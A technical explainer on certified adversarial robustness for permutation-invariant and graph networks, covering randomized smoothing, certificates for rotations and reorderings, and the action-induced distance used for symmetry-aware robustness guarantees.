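# Certified robustness for permutation-invariant and graph-isomorphism-invariant networks

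## Symmetric networks and what a robustness certificate proves

A permutation-invariant network is a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the items in its input. Such networks suit data that has no natural order, such as a point cloud, the list of points in space that a laser scanner returns for an object. The points can be listed in any order and still describe the same object. A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A program has to number the nodes before it can compute with them, but this numbering is also arbitrary. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the nodes of one gives the other, and a graph-isomorphism-invariant network returns the same output for both. Graph networks are widely used. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) lists applications from discovering antibiotics to estimating travel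 times in Google Maps.

Many trained networks change their output after a tiny, deliberate change to the input; researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A robustness certificate proves that the prediction stays the same for every input in a stated set around the given one. A symmetric network's design provides part of that proof, since reordering the input cannot change the answer. Most of the difficulty is in proving that the prediction stays the same when somebody also moves the points or rewires the graph.

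### Groups, orbits and three actions

A group is a set of transformations in which composing any two, or undoing any one, gives another transformation in the set. The rotations of space form a group, because two rotations in a row make another rotation and any rotation can be undone by rotating back. Rotations of up to 10 degrees do not form a group, because two of them can combine into a rotation of 20 degrees.

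A group acts on inputs when each member g turns an input x into an input g·x, the identity leaves x unchanged, and applying two members in succession has the same effect as applying their product. The orbit of x is the set of inputs that members of the group can turn x into. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, defines two kinds of symmetric function. For every g and x, an invariant function f satisfies f(g·x) = f(x), and an equivariant function satisfies f(g·x) = g·f(x), so transforming the input by g also transforms the output by g.

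A matrix X with one row per point and one column per coordinate can represent a cloud of N points in D dimensions. Applying a rotation matrix R to every point changes X to XRᵀ. In the plane, for example, a quarter turn anticlockwise sends the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) to (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Rotation matrices satisfy RᵀR = I and have determinant 1. Matrices that satisfy the same equation but have determinant −1 involve a reflection, so the literature distinguishes SO(D), the group of rotations, from O(D), which also contains the reflections.

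Reordering the N points changes the order of the rows of X but not the geometry. The reordered matrix is PX, where P is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere. There are N! such matrices (3,628,800 for ten points), and they form the group S(N).

A graph is usually represented by an adjacency matrix A, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere, and a matrix X of node features. Renaming the nodes also applies a permutation matrix P, but it reorders both the rows and the columns of A, so A becomes PAPᵀ while X becomes PX. For example, if nodes 1 and 2 swap names in a three-node path with edges 1–2 and 2–3, the edges become 1–2 and 1–3. Four of the nine entries of A change, although the graph's structure is the same.

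Whether a network should be invariant or equivariant depends on the task. A molecule's toxicity does not depend on its position or orientation in space or on how a chemist numbers its atoms, so a toxicity classifier should be invariant. The forces on the atoms are vectors that must rotate with the molecule (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023, *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*), so a network that predicts them should be equivariant.

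### How a network becomes independent of order

For sets, the standard recipe comes from Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*. A first network φ processes each element separately, the results go into one sum, and a second network ρ reads the sum:

f(X) = ρ( φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_N) )

Suppose the elements are 3, 1 and 2, and φ(x) = (x, x²). The sum of the φ values is (6, 14) in any order, and ρ receives only that sum. Requiring this form loses little generality. Zaheer and colleagues proved that every order-independent function has this form when the elements come from a countable collection, but for real-valued elements they proved it only for sets of a fixed size.

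*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a point-cloud network that takes the largest value in each coordinate instead of the sum. In the example this gives (3, 9), again in any order. Only the element 3 matters here, so deleting the 1 or the 2, or adding a 2.5, has no effect. More generally, Qi and colleagues proved that if the pooled vector has K coordinates, a "critical" subset of at most K points determines the output. This helps robustness when a disturbance spares the critical points, but an attacker can target them.

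An alternative is to sort the points into a fixed order and use an ordinary network. Qi and colleagues argue against this because, in more than one dimension, a small movement of the points can reshuffle the sorted list, whatever ordering is used.

Graph networks mostly rely on message passing. In each round, every node gathers its neighbours' features with a sum, a mean or a maximum and combines the result with its own features. For example, if the nodes on the path 1–2–3 have features 1, 2 and 5, and each node adds its neighbours' values to its own, the new values are 3, 8 and 7. If nodes 1 and 2 swap names, the same rule gives 8, 3 and 7. The layer is equivariant because renaming the nodes only reorders its output. A final sum over all nodes gives 18 in both cases and makes the whole network invariant. After T rounds, a node's value can depend only on nodes at most T edges away, which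 helps limit the damage from one altered edge.

Exact invariance to permutations, the group S(N), does not make a network robust to other transformations, such as the rotations in SO(3). *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested rotations on four point-cloud networks, including the permutation-invariant PointNet, using ModelNet40, a benchmark of computer-designed objects in 40 classes. In more than 95% of cases, the attack found a rotation that caused a misclassification within ten tries per object. A second attack, which had access to the networks' internals and added a slight stretch to the rotation, also succeeded more than 95% of the time, with angles of at most 2.81 degrees. PointNet contains a small subnetwork trained to bring each cloud into a standard pose, but nothing guarantees that it will do so.

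According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), an attacker can also change a graph network's prediction for a chosen node by altering very few nearby edges and features.

### Attacks and certificates

If someone finds a perturbed input that changes a prediction, the prediction is not robust at that size of perturbation, and anyone can check the counterexample. But a failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because a better attack may succeed. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) show how misleading failed attacks can be for graph networks in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* They catalogued 49 published defences, picked seven popular ones, and designed a new attack for each with full knowledge of how the defence worked. All seven were less robust than their inventors had reported, and some did worse than a plain network with no defence.

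Mujkanovic and colleagues describe attacks as upper bounds on robustness and certificates as lower bounds. If a certificate guarantees that a prediction withstands any change of up to two edges, and an attack flips it by changing six, then the smallest number of changes that flips the prediction is from three to six. Closing that gap requires a better attack or proof.

Certificates are usually sound but not complete (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*). If the method certifies an input, the prediction is stable over the stated set, but an input it fails to certify may or may not be vulnerable.

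A stable prediction can also be wrong, so a network that is confidently wrong about an input can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that an input an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate too, so a certificate alone doesn't show whether an attack has taken place. Their extreme case is a classifier that returns the same label for everything, which is useless even though every input gets a certificate.

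For this reason the usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated perturbation size. The constant classifier scores badly on this measure. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share of correct and stable predictions. A low figure can therefore result from either a fragile model or a weak proof method.

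### Deterministic and probabilistic proofs

Deterministic methods analyse the network itself. The simplest is interval propagation, which starts with a range for each input coordinate and computes a range for every neuron in turn. For example, if a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2a − b lies between 1.2 and 1.8. If the lowest possible score of the winning class at the last layer exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction is proved to be the same for every input in the given ranges. The ranges grow looser from layer to layer because the method doesn't track which combinations of values can occur together. Computing an exact answer is infeasible for large networks in general. As Brau and colleagues note, complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the common neurons that replace negative values with zero.

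Probabilistic methods treat the model as a black box, run it many times on noisy inputs and draw a statistical conclusion. The resulting certificate has a small probability, often written α, of being wrong because of unlucky sampling, which is different from the probability that an attack succeeds.

The black-box approach is more general but takes more computing time. Zargarbashi and colleagues give a recent comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at a perturbation size of 0.14. Randomized smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 56.08% with 2,000 runs of the network per image, while a deterministic method from 2023 reached 35.0% with one run. The architectures differ, so the gap is only indicative. Generality matters a lot for symmetric networks because a deterministic method needs a valid rule for every pooling and message-passing step, while smoothing only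 requires that the model can run.

### Gaussian smoothing, step by step

Most certificates that exploit symmetry are based on randomized smoothing. The version derived below is the one that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, written in the matrix form that Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) use for point clouds in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*.

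The base classifier g can be any classifier that maps a matrix X to a label. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of X gives a noisy copy Z. The smoothed classifier f returns the label that g is most likely to assign to Z. We write y for that label and p for its probability, and assume p is above one half.

A perturbation Δ changes the input to X + Δ, and the noise is now centred there. The label y is safe if g still returns it for more than half of the new noisy copies. Only p is known about g, so the proof must hold even for the worst classifier consistent with p.

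To find the worst one, imagine an opponent who may design g freely, provided that y keeps probability p around X. The opponent wants y to be as rare as possible around X + Δ. The best plan is to assign y to those matrices Z that are common around X and uncommon around X + Δ. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities, new over old, is

exp( (2⟨Z − X, Δ⟩ − ‖Δ‖²) / 2σ² )

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of Δ. The ratio depends on Z only through ⟨Z − X, Δ⟩, that is, through how far Z lies from X in the direction of the perturbation. The opponent therefore cuts the space with a flat boundary at right angles to Δ and gives the label y to the near side. That this choice is optimal follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests.

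Along the direction of Δ the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a value, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For the near side to have probability p around X, the boundary must sit at distance σΦ⁻¹(p). Around X + Δ the centre has moved ‖Δ‖ closer to the boundary, and the probability of y falls to

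Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ )

This exceeds one half exactly when ‖Δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The right-hand side is the certified radius.

With p = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84 and the radius is about 0.42. A perturbation of size 0.3 can lower the probability of y to about 0.60 at worst, so y is still the majority class. In a point cloud, the radius applies to the perturbation of all points together. One point may move by 0.42 while the others stay fixed, or each of 1,024 points may move by about 0.013.

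Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight. For any larger perturbation, some base classifier with the same p would change its label, so the guarantee can be improved only by knowing more about g. Given an upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up label as well, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

In practice, nobody knows p exactly for a neural network, so one draws samples, counts the votes for y and computes a lower confidence bound on p. If 800 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the label y, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.76, and the radius shrinks from 0.42 to about 0.35. Large radii require many more samples. Certifying a radius of 4σ at that confidence takes roughly 100,000, even when every sample agrees. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier f, not the original network g, which may be as fragile as before.

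A larger σ increases the certified radius for a given p, but the added noise also obscures the input and usually lowers p. In the original ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5.

### Two questions about symmetry

Papers on robustness and symmetry tend to address one of two problems, which are easy to confuse because they are described in similar terms.

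In the first, the model may react to a transformation, and the aim is to prove that its prediction stays stable within a limited range. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, verify image networks this way against rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. A certificate might cover every rotation of a photograph up to 10 degrees. A model that is rotation-invariant by construction doesn't need this certificate, because its prediction is the same at every angle. Schuchardt and colleagues add that this line of work implicitly assumes large transformations are easy to spot, which makes sense for a photograph on its side but not for a molecule, since a molecule rotated by 180 degrees is still the same molecule.

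The second problem is to determine how robust a model that provably ignores a transformation is to all other perturbations, such as noise in the coordinates or a few false edges. Schuchardt and Günnemann call the two directions orthogonal. Suppose a permutation-invariant smoothed classifier has the radius 0.42 from above, and we move the points by 0.3 in total and then shuffle the rows. The new matrix may be so far from the old one that the plain radius does not cover it, but the label cannot have changed, because undoing the shuffle leaves a perturbation of 0.3. A guarantee that includes such inputs is called an orbit-based certificate. Invariance might also allow a stronger guarantee than this, because the opponent in the derivation could choose a classifier with a flat boundary, and such a classifier is usually not symmetric.

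## Certificates for rotations and translations, and where they stop working

A photo classifier may change its answer when someone rotates the picture. Testing a thousand angles between −10 and 10 degrees proves nothing about the infinitely many others. The two main ways to certify the whole range are to divide it into short intervals and bound every image that each interval can produce, or to add random noise to the angle and derive a certificate from the classifier's votes on the rotated copies. Both rely on small changes of angle having limited effects. Mirror reflections and reorderings have no angle to vary, so parts of both methods fail for them.

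### Bounding every image in an interval

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the starting point for several of the interval methods. To rotate an image, a program works out where each pixel of the new image came from in the old one. That place usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the nearest values, a step called bilinear interpolation. The brightness of each pixel then follows a crooked but continuous curve as the angle changes. DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines, in three steps:

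1. It computes the pixel's brightness at a number of sampled angles and fits a line that stays below all the samples and as close to them as possible on average.
2. It computes a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change per degree.
3. It uses that limit to check the angles between the samples, and lowers the line if necessary.

Suppose the gap is 0.02 in the middle of a piece 0.1 degrees wide, and it can change by at most 0.3 per degree. No angle in the piece is more than 0.05 degrees from the middle, so the gap is at least 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.005 throughout, and the line is safe. If the result were negative, DeepG would divide the piece further or move the line down. The upper line works the same way. A verifier then passes the bounds through the network, much as in interval propagation. Because the bounds are functions of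 the angle, they keep some of the information that all the pixels turn together.

Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA reworked these steps for graphics processors in a 2026 tool called Super-DeepG. They proved that the best line in the first step always touches at least one sample, because a line that touched none could be raised, so the program can try each sample in turn instead of calling an optimisation solver. On MNIST handwritten digits, DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 98% of the test images for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, but Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per image instead of 211. Part of this 526-fold speedup comes from hardware, because the original DeepG cannot use a graphics processor.

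On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Super-DeepG certified 65% of images for rotations up to 10 degrees, while the network classified 74% correctly without rotation. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it certified 18% for rotations up to 5 degrees. Each result covers only 100 test images, so the percentages are rough.

On MNIST, narrowing the intervals from 6 degrees to 1 degree raised the certified share from 86% to 98%. FGV, a faster method, bounds each operation in the rotation (the cosine, the sine, the blending) separately instead of bounding the whole map at once. On the CIFAR-10 network, its certified share never rose above 23%, however finely Cohen and colleagues divided the range. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) similarly criticizes Semantify-NN, an older method that passes bounds through the image transformation,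 for often producing loose or uninformative results.

Changes of camera position are harder to certify. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) certifies networks against perspective changes, such as tilting the camera by up to 5 degrees. The certified share was 61% on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10 for roll, an ordinary rotation of the image, but 5% and 10% for pitch. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it was zero for all six kinds of camera movement. The paper attributes this to fragile networks, but the verifier also ran out of time in 178 cases, so some of those predictions may have been stable.

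### Adding noise to the angle

Gaussian smoothing of the coordinates works poorly for rotations. If every point of a 1,024-point cloud lies at distance 1 from the axis, a 10-degree rotation moves each point by about 0.17 and the whole cloud by about 5.6 in L2 norm, far more than the radius of 0.42 in the earlier example. But the attacker chooses only the angle, so it makes sense to add the noise to the angle instead.

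The smoothed classifier rotates the input by many random angles and takes the majority label. If an attacker rotates the input by α and the classifier then rotates it by a random angle ε, the total rotation is α + ε. The attack only shifts the centre of the noise, so the proof from the previous section applies in one dimension. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees and a label that wins 90% of the votes, the certified range is 20 × Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 25.6 degrees in each direction, regardless of the number of points.

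This argument needs two successive transformations to add up to one. In Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, the authors sort the transformations of point clouds by how far that holds:

- A transformation is **additive** if applying it with parameter α and then with β is the same as applying it once with α + β. Rotations about a fixed axis are additive. So are twists, which turn each point by an angle proportional to its height, as in wringing out a towel.
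- It is **composable** if two applications always equal a single one, but with a parameter that may depend on α and β in a complicated way. Rotations about arbitrary axes are composable. They are not additive, because 10 degrees about one axis followed by 10 degrees about another does not make 20 degrees about the axis midway between them.
- It is **indirectly composable** if a second, composable transformation can turn any of its outputs into any other. Tapering, which narrows an object towards one end, belongs here. It multiplies the width at height z by 1 + θz. Doing this twice with θ = 0.2 gives 1 + 0.4z + 0.04z², and no single taper produces the last term.

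Every additive transformation is composable, and every composable one is indirectly composable.

For tapering, Chu and colleagues use a second transformation that adds numbers to the coordinates. They smooth with Gaussian noise on the coordinates, taper the cloud by a series of sampled amounts, and compute a certified radius around each result. If the cloud moves no further than the radius between one sample and the next, the certificates overlap and cover the whole range. They treat general rotations in the same way. Suppose each sampled rotation of a 64-point cloud has a certified radius of 0.42 and all points lie within distance 1 of the centre. Rotating the cloud by a further t radians moves it by at most 8t, so each sample covers every rotation within about 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees, of it.

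The table gives certified accuracies on ModelNet40 for PointNet models with 64 points and compares them with results from DeepG3D, a deterministic method for point clouds that Lorenz and colleagues published in 2021. A dash means DeepG3D has no result for that range.

| Transformation | Range | DeepG3D | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about one fixed axis | ±20° | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Rotation about one fixed axis | ±180° | – | 81.3% |
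| Rotations about three axes in turn | ±5° each | 49.6% | 69.2% |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 10° | – | 69.2% |
| Twist | ±20° | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 23.9% | 76.5% |

The gain is largest for twists, from 20.3% to 83.8%. But DeepG3D's guarantees are certain, while TPC's hold with 99.9% confidence and apply only to a smoothed classifier. Chu and colleagues also trained their networks on transformed clouds, which may explain part of the gap.

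The difference grows with the number of points. For rotations of up to 3 degrees about one axis, DeepG3D's certified accuracy fell from 79.1% with 64 points to 32.3% with 1,024, while TPC's rose from 86.6% to 90.5%. According to Chu and colleagues, the deterministic bounds lose precision mainly in the pooling layers, which make PointNet permutation-invariant. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues published a related smoothing method for deformed point clouds, 3DeformRS, in 2022.

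### The interpolation problem

A program can rotate a point cloud exactly, but rotating an image requires blending pixels. Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice therefore gives a slightly different, blurrier result than rotating it by 30 degrees once. Image rotations are thus not additive, or even composable, and a certificate that does not account for this difference is invalid.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev certified images by smoothing in 2020 and had to bound this error. In *TSS* (2021), Li, Weber and colleagues found a bound that takes less computation. They add noise to the pixels, compute a certified radius at a set of sampled angles, and prove that every angle in between gives an image within that radius. Computing a radius takes thousands of runs of the network, but measuring how far an image moves only takes rotating it, so they use a coarse set of angles for the radii and a much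 finer set for the distances. For CIFAR-10 they used 556 coarse angles with 200 fine ones in each gap, so they avoided computing a separate radius for each of more than 110,000 angles.

TSS certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations up to 10 degrees, compared with 62.5% for DeepG. For rotations up to 30 degrees, TSS certified 63.6% and DeepG 10.6%. On ImageNet, TSS certified 30.4% of images at 30 degrees, while Fischer and colleagues' method had reached 16%, and only against randomly chosen angles. Each ImageNet certificate took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds. Super-DeepG now certifies 65% of CIFAR-10 images at 10 degrees with a deterministic proof, so smoothing has a much smaller advantage on small images than it had in 2021, although the TSS and Super-DeepG figures come from different networks and test samples.

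### A reflection leaves two inputs to check

Robustness to reflection in a fixed mirror can be certified exactly with two evaluations of the network, because the attacker can produce only the original object and its mirror image. A reflection has no continuous parameter, so there is no range to divide and no small reflection to start from.

Adding noise would not improve on this. Suppose the smoothed classifier flips the input with probability 0.3, and a label wins 70% of the votes. The base classifier must give that label to the original but not to the mirror image, so reflecting the input would reduce the label's share to 30%. The label is safe only if it wins all the votes, which can be checked directly by evaluating the base classifier on the original and its mirror image.

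If the attacker may also tilt the mirror, the set of possible transformations is continuous again, but the methods for rotations can handle it. Tilting a mirror by 5 degrees has the same effect as reflecting in the original mirror and then rotating by 10 degrees. More generally, every member of O(3) that is not a rotation equals one fixed reflection followed by a rotation. One can therefore run a rotation certificate on the object and again on its mirror image. This doubles the computation and, if the certificates are probabilistic, requires a slightly stricter confidence level for each.

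### A reordering has too many versions

One could certify a network against reorderings in the same way, by trying them all, if the input were small enough. Ten points have 3,628,800 possible orders, which would take about an hour to check at a millisecond each. For 1,024 points, a common size in these experiments, the number of orders has 2,640 digits, which is far too many to check.

Interval bounds are too loose to make the method work for permutations. If the list (3, 1, 2) is reordered in an unknown way, each position can hold any value from 1 to 3, so the intervals also include lists such as (1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3). Interval propagation therefore bounds the sum between 3 and 9, although it is 6 in every order. For rotations, one could tighten such bounds by halving the interval of angles. For permutations, one would have to fix which element comes first, then second, and so on, which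 leads back to checking all N! orders.

Sampling transformations and covering the gaps between them, as TSS and TPC do, fails for a similar reason: there are too many permutations to cover. A few hundred samples of an angle leave only small gaps because an angle has one parameter. For 1,024 points, a certificate that covered an order and every order one swap away from it would cover 523,777 orders. Covering all the orders would still take at least 10²⁶³³ such certificates.

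The ordinary methods work well against an attacker who shifts an image by whole pixels, even though these shifts are discrete, so discreteness alone isn't the obstacle. There are only about 1,250 shifts of up to 20 pixels, few enough to try one by one, and two successive shifts add up to a single shift. Li and colleagues used this additivity by drawing continuous noise, rounding it to whole pixels and applying the formula for additive transformations. On CIFAR-10 this gave a certified accuracy of 80.8% for shifts of up to 20 pixels, against 65.0% for methods that try every shift. Trying every shift is exact for the network under test, so the gap must come from differences between the classifiers.

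The basic theorem in TSS doesn't require continuity either. It compares how likely each parameter is before and after the attack, and this comparison also makes sense for a finite set of permutations. Li and colleagues introduce continuity when they define composable transformations, which they call resolvable, by requiring the combined parameter to be a continuously differentiable function of the noise. To smooth over permutations, one would have to choose a distribution of random reorderings and calculate how much it overlaps with a reordered copy of itself.

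A certificate for a limited range also needs a notion of a small reordering. Several are possible, and they disagree:

- **Number of swaps.** With 1,024 points there are 523,776 ways to swap one pair, which a computer can check, but about 137 billion orders that take exactly two swaps.
- **Distance moved in the list.** Swapping neighbours moves two items by one place each, while swapping the first and last of 1,024 items moves them by 1,023 places each. Both count as one swap.
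- **Change in the input matrix.** Swapping two points that are a distance d apart in space changes the matrix by √2 × d. The ordinary Gaussian radius of 0.42 therefore already covers any single swap of points less than about 0.30 apart, even for a network that depends on their order.

The right choice depends on what an attacker can do and which changes people would overlook. The choice is easier for rotations, because rotating by a small angle is a minor change by every relevant measure.

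### Smoothing over word order

Text is an obvious place to try this because word order matters, but small changes often leave the meaning intact. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) presents a smoothing method for four kinds of changes to text, including reordering. It cites an earlier attack that cut accuracy by an average of 18.3% for LSTM networks, which read text word by word, and 15.4% for BERT, a transformer.

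Their smoothed classifier divides the positions in a text into groups, shuffles the words within each group at random, and takes the majority label over many shuffles. They measure an attack by adding up how many places each word moves. In their experiments a group has 2λ words, and the certified radius is

λ × (p − q)

where p is a lower bound on the vote share of the winning label and q an upper bound on that of the runner-up. If λ is 50, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the radius is 40. That would cover 20 separate swaps of neighbouring words, or one swap of two words 20 places apart.

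Zhang and colleagues tested Text-CRS on 500 texts from each of three collections: news articles, Amazon reviews and film reviews. Certified accuracy for reordering was between 91.8% and 95.6% with BERT, and between 83.4% and 92.4% with an LSTM. Ordinary BERT models scored between 91.5% and 94.4% on unaltered text, so the protection hardly reduced accuracy. These figures are not tied to a particular radius, and certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. In another test, which used only texts on which a reordering attack had fooled an undefended model, Text-CRS reached an average certified accuracy of 86.9%. But SAFER, a defence against synonym substitution that offers no guarantee for word order, still classified 80.0% of these texts correctly.

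The proof has a problem because its noise model doesn't match the method's shuffles. It treats each word's position as a real number, adds independent noise between −λ and λ, and differentiates the vote share with respect to the position. In the actual method, positions are whole numbers and two words can never share one. For example, if a text of 16 different words is shuffled within two fixed blocks of eight, λ is 4, and the formula gives a radius of 4 when the label wins every vote. Swapping the eighth and ninth words moves each by one place, for a total of 2, so the certificate should cover it. But the swap changes which words are in each block, so no order that was possible before it is possible after it. A base classifier could therefore give every new order a label other than the certified one.

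The formula is therefore wrong for fixed blocks. Zhang and colleagues describe dividing the positions into groups at random, so some orders are possible both before and after an attack. They do not calculate this overlap in the proof, so the radii for partial shuffles lack a valid derivation, and the certified accuracies that depend on them are best read as estimates.

At the highest noise level the method shuffles the whole text, and the guarantee is sound for a simpler reason: every starting order leads to the same distribution of shuffled texts, so the smoothed classifier cannot depend on word order. The formula gives a radius of at most half the length of the text, although every reordering is safe. BERT still had a certified accuracy of 94.4% on the news articles and 91.8% on the film reviews. Recognising the topic of an article or the mood of a review evidently requires little information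 about word order. Shuffling the whole text would remove the information needed for tasks that do depend on word order.

A network that is permutation-invariant by construction ignores the order without any shuffling, so it needs no certificate against reordering.

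## Measuring a perturbation when relabelling changes nothing

Most robustness certificates cover every input within some distance of the given one, but reordering an input counts as a large change under the usual distances. Suppose a point cloud consists of (0, 0) and (3, 0), and we move the second point to (3.1, 0) and swap their order. The L2 distance between the old and new matrices is √(3.1² + 3²), or about 4.3, although the shape has hardly changed. Schuchardt and colleagues wanted a distance that ignores the reordering but still measures the 0.1 movement, and they proved that only one distance meets three reasonable requirements.

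### Three requirements on a distance

Let d be an ordinary distance, such as the L2 distance between coordinate matrices, and let G be a group of transformations that do not change what the input represents. The new distance, written d_G here, should have these properties:

1. Transforming the perturbed input has no effect, so d_G(x, g·x′) = d_G(x, x′) for every g in G. Otherwise a model could count as robust to x′ and still fail on a renumbered copy of it.
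2. d_G is never larger than d. Sensor noise and measurement errors that are small under d then stay small.
3. d_G is the largest function with the other two properties. This excludes trivial solutions, such as a distance of zero between any two inputs.

The only function that satisfies all three is

d_G(x, x′) = min over g in G of d(x, g·x′)

Schuchardt and colleagues call it the action-induced distance. It is the distance from x to the nearest member of the orbit of x′, which is the distance left after aligning x′ with x as closely as the group allows. In the example, swapping the rows back reduces the distance to 0.1.

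The proof is short. Take any x and x′. Since transforming x′ has no effect on d_G, and d_G never exceeds d,

d_G(x, x′) = d_G(x, g·x′) ≤ d(x, g·x′) for every g in G

So d_G(x, x′) cannot exceed the smallest value on the right. This minimum is itself admissible. It is no larger than d, because g can be the identity. It also does not change when x′ is replaced by h·x′, because the candidates become gh·x′ and gh runs through the whole group as g does. The minimum is therefore the largest function allowed.

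Applying the same reordering, rotation, reflection or translation to two inputs preserves the L2 distance between them, so it doesn't matter which of the two gets aligned. Rescaling changes that distance. If both inputs could be rescaled freely, any two clouds could be shrunk until they almost coincided, and every distance would be zero. Schuchardt and colleagues discuss a variant for transformations that change distances, but it requires robustness around every transformed copy of the clean input instead of the one given.

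### Registration distance and graph edit distance

For point clouds, G can contain all combinations of a reordering P, a rotation R and a translation t, which turn X into P(XRᵀ + 1tᵀ), where 1 is a column of ones. The action-induced distance is then the registration distance from computer vision, which measures the mismatch left after the best pairing of points and the best rigid motion. The two clouds above are segments of length 3 and 3.1. Once their midpoints coincide, each end is off by 0.05, so the registration distance is √(2 × 0.05²), or about 0.07. This is smaller than 0.1 because a rigid motion can spread the error over both ends.

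For graphs, d counts the entries in which two adjacency matrices differ, and G = S(N) acts by sending A to PAPᵀ. The action-induced distance is the graph edit distance, the fewest edges one must insert or delete to make one graph isomorphic to the other. An undirected edge fills two entries of the matrix, so the entry count is twice the edge count. The examples here count edges.

The path on four nodes with edges 12, 23 and 34 can be perturbed by flipping pairs of nodes, which means deleting the edge between two nodes if there is one and inserting it if there isn't. Flipping all six pairs gives the edges 13, 14 and 24, which form the path 3–1–4–2. This is the original path with its nodes relabelled, so the edit distance up to relabelling is zero, even after six edits, the most that four nodes allow.

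A larger budget under the ordinary distance would not solve this problem. A budget of six flips includes the renumbered path, but it also includes every other graph on four nodes, since four nodes have only six possible edges. A classifier certified at that budget would have to give all of these graphs the same label, which would make it useless.

Schuchardt and colleagues allow separate costs for inserting and deleting edges and for inserting and deleting node attributes. If an insertion costs 4 and a deletion costs 1, a budget of 3 permits three deletions but no insertion. Unequal costs also make the distance depend on direction. Turning the path into a four-node cycle costs 4, while turning the cycle back into a path costs 1. Giving one kind of edit an infinite cost rules it out.

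Both distances already existed. Schuchardt and colleagues contributed the argument that robustness should be measured this way whenever a task has a symmetry. Any distance that is already invariant to the symmetry group satisfies their definition, because aligning the inputs leaves it unchanged. These distances include the optimal transport distances between graphs that other certificates use.

### Undo the transformation before comparing outputs

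Because predicted forces should rotate with the molecule, one cannot simply compare the outputs before and after a transformation. Schuchardt and colleagues first undo, in the output, the transformation applied to the input. A prediction f(x) is robust in their sense if

d_out( f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′) ) ≤ δ

for every g in G and every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Here d_out measures the difference between two outputs, ε is the size of the perturbation and δ is the tolerated change. For a classifier, δ is zero and the label must not change at all. The attacker may make any small perturbation and then apply any transformation in G, which together reach exactly the inputs within action-induced distance ε of x. We will call this symmetry-aware robustness.

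For example, suppose the force on an atom is (1, 0) and we rotate the molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise. A correct model now predicts (0, 1). Rotating that back gives (1, 0), so the difference is zero. If a model still predicts (1, 0), rotating it back gives (0, −1), a difference of about 1.4. We should not use an action-induced distance for the outputs too, because some rotation always turns one vector into another of the same length. The distance would be zero even if the model rotated its forces in arbitrary directions.

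If only some of the outputs matter, one has to undo the transformation before selecting them. When nodes 1 and 2 of a graph swap names, the output for the old node 1 appears in position 2, so comparing position 1 before and after the swap would compare two different nodes.

The definition includes several older ones as special cases. If G contains only the identity, it reduces to ordinary robustness. If ε = 0, the attacker can only transform the input, and δ bounds the equivariance error, a standard measure of how far a model departs from exact symmetry. For a task whose answer should not change under the transformation, a certificate that covered every angle would also have ε = 0. A certificate for rotations up to 10 degrees fits if we restrict g to those rotations, although they do not form a group.

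### A certificate for one input covers its whole orbit

If a model has the symmetry by construction, one proof of ordinary robustness also establishes symmetry-aware robustness. Without that symmetry, the condition has to be shown for every g, which for a cloud of 1,024 points could mean a separate proof for each of the 1,024! orderings.

Schuchardt and Günnemann proved that if a classifier f is invariant under G, and a certificate shows that f returns the label y for every input in a set B, then f also returns y on the orbit of every input in B. Any member of such an orbit has the form g·z, with g in G and z in B. Invariance gives f(g·z) = f(z), and the certificate gives f(z) = y. This orbit theorem holds for any invariant classifier, however B was obtained, so it applies to both smoothing and deterministic methods.

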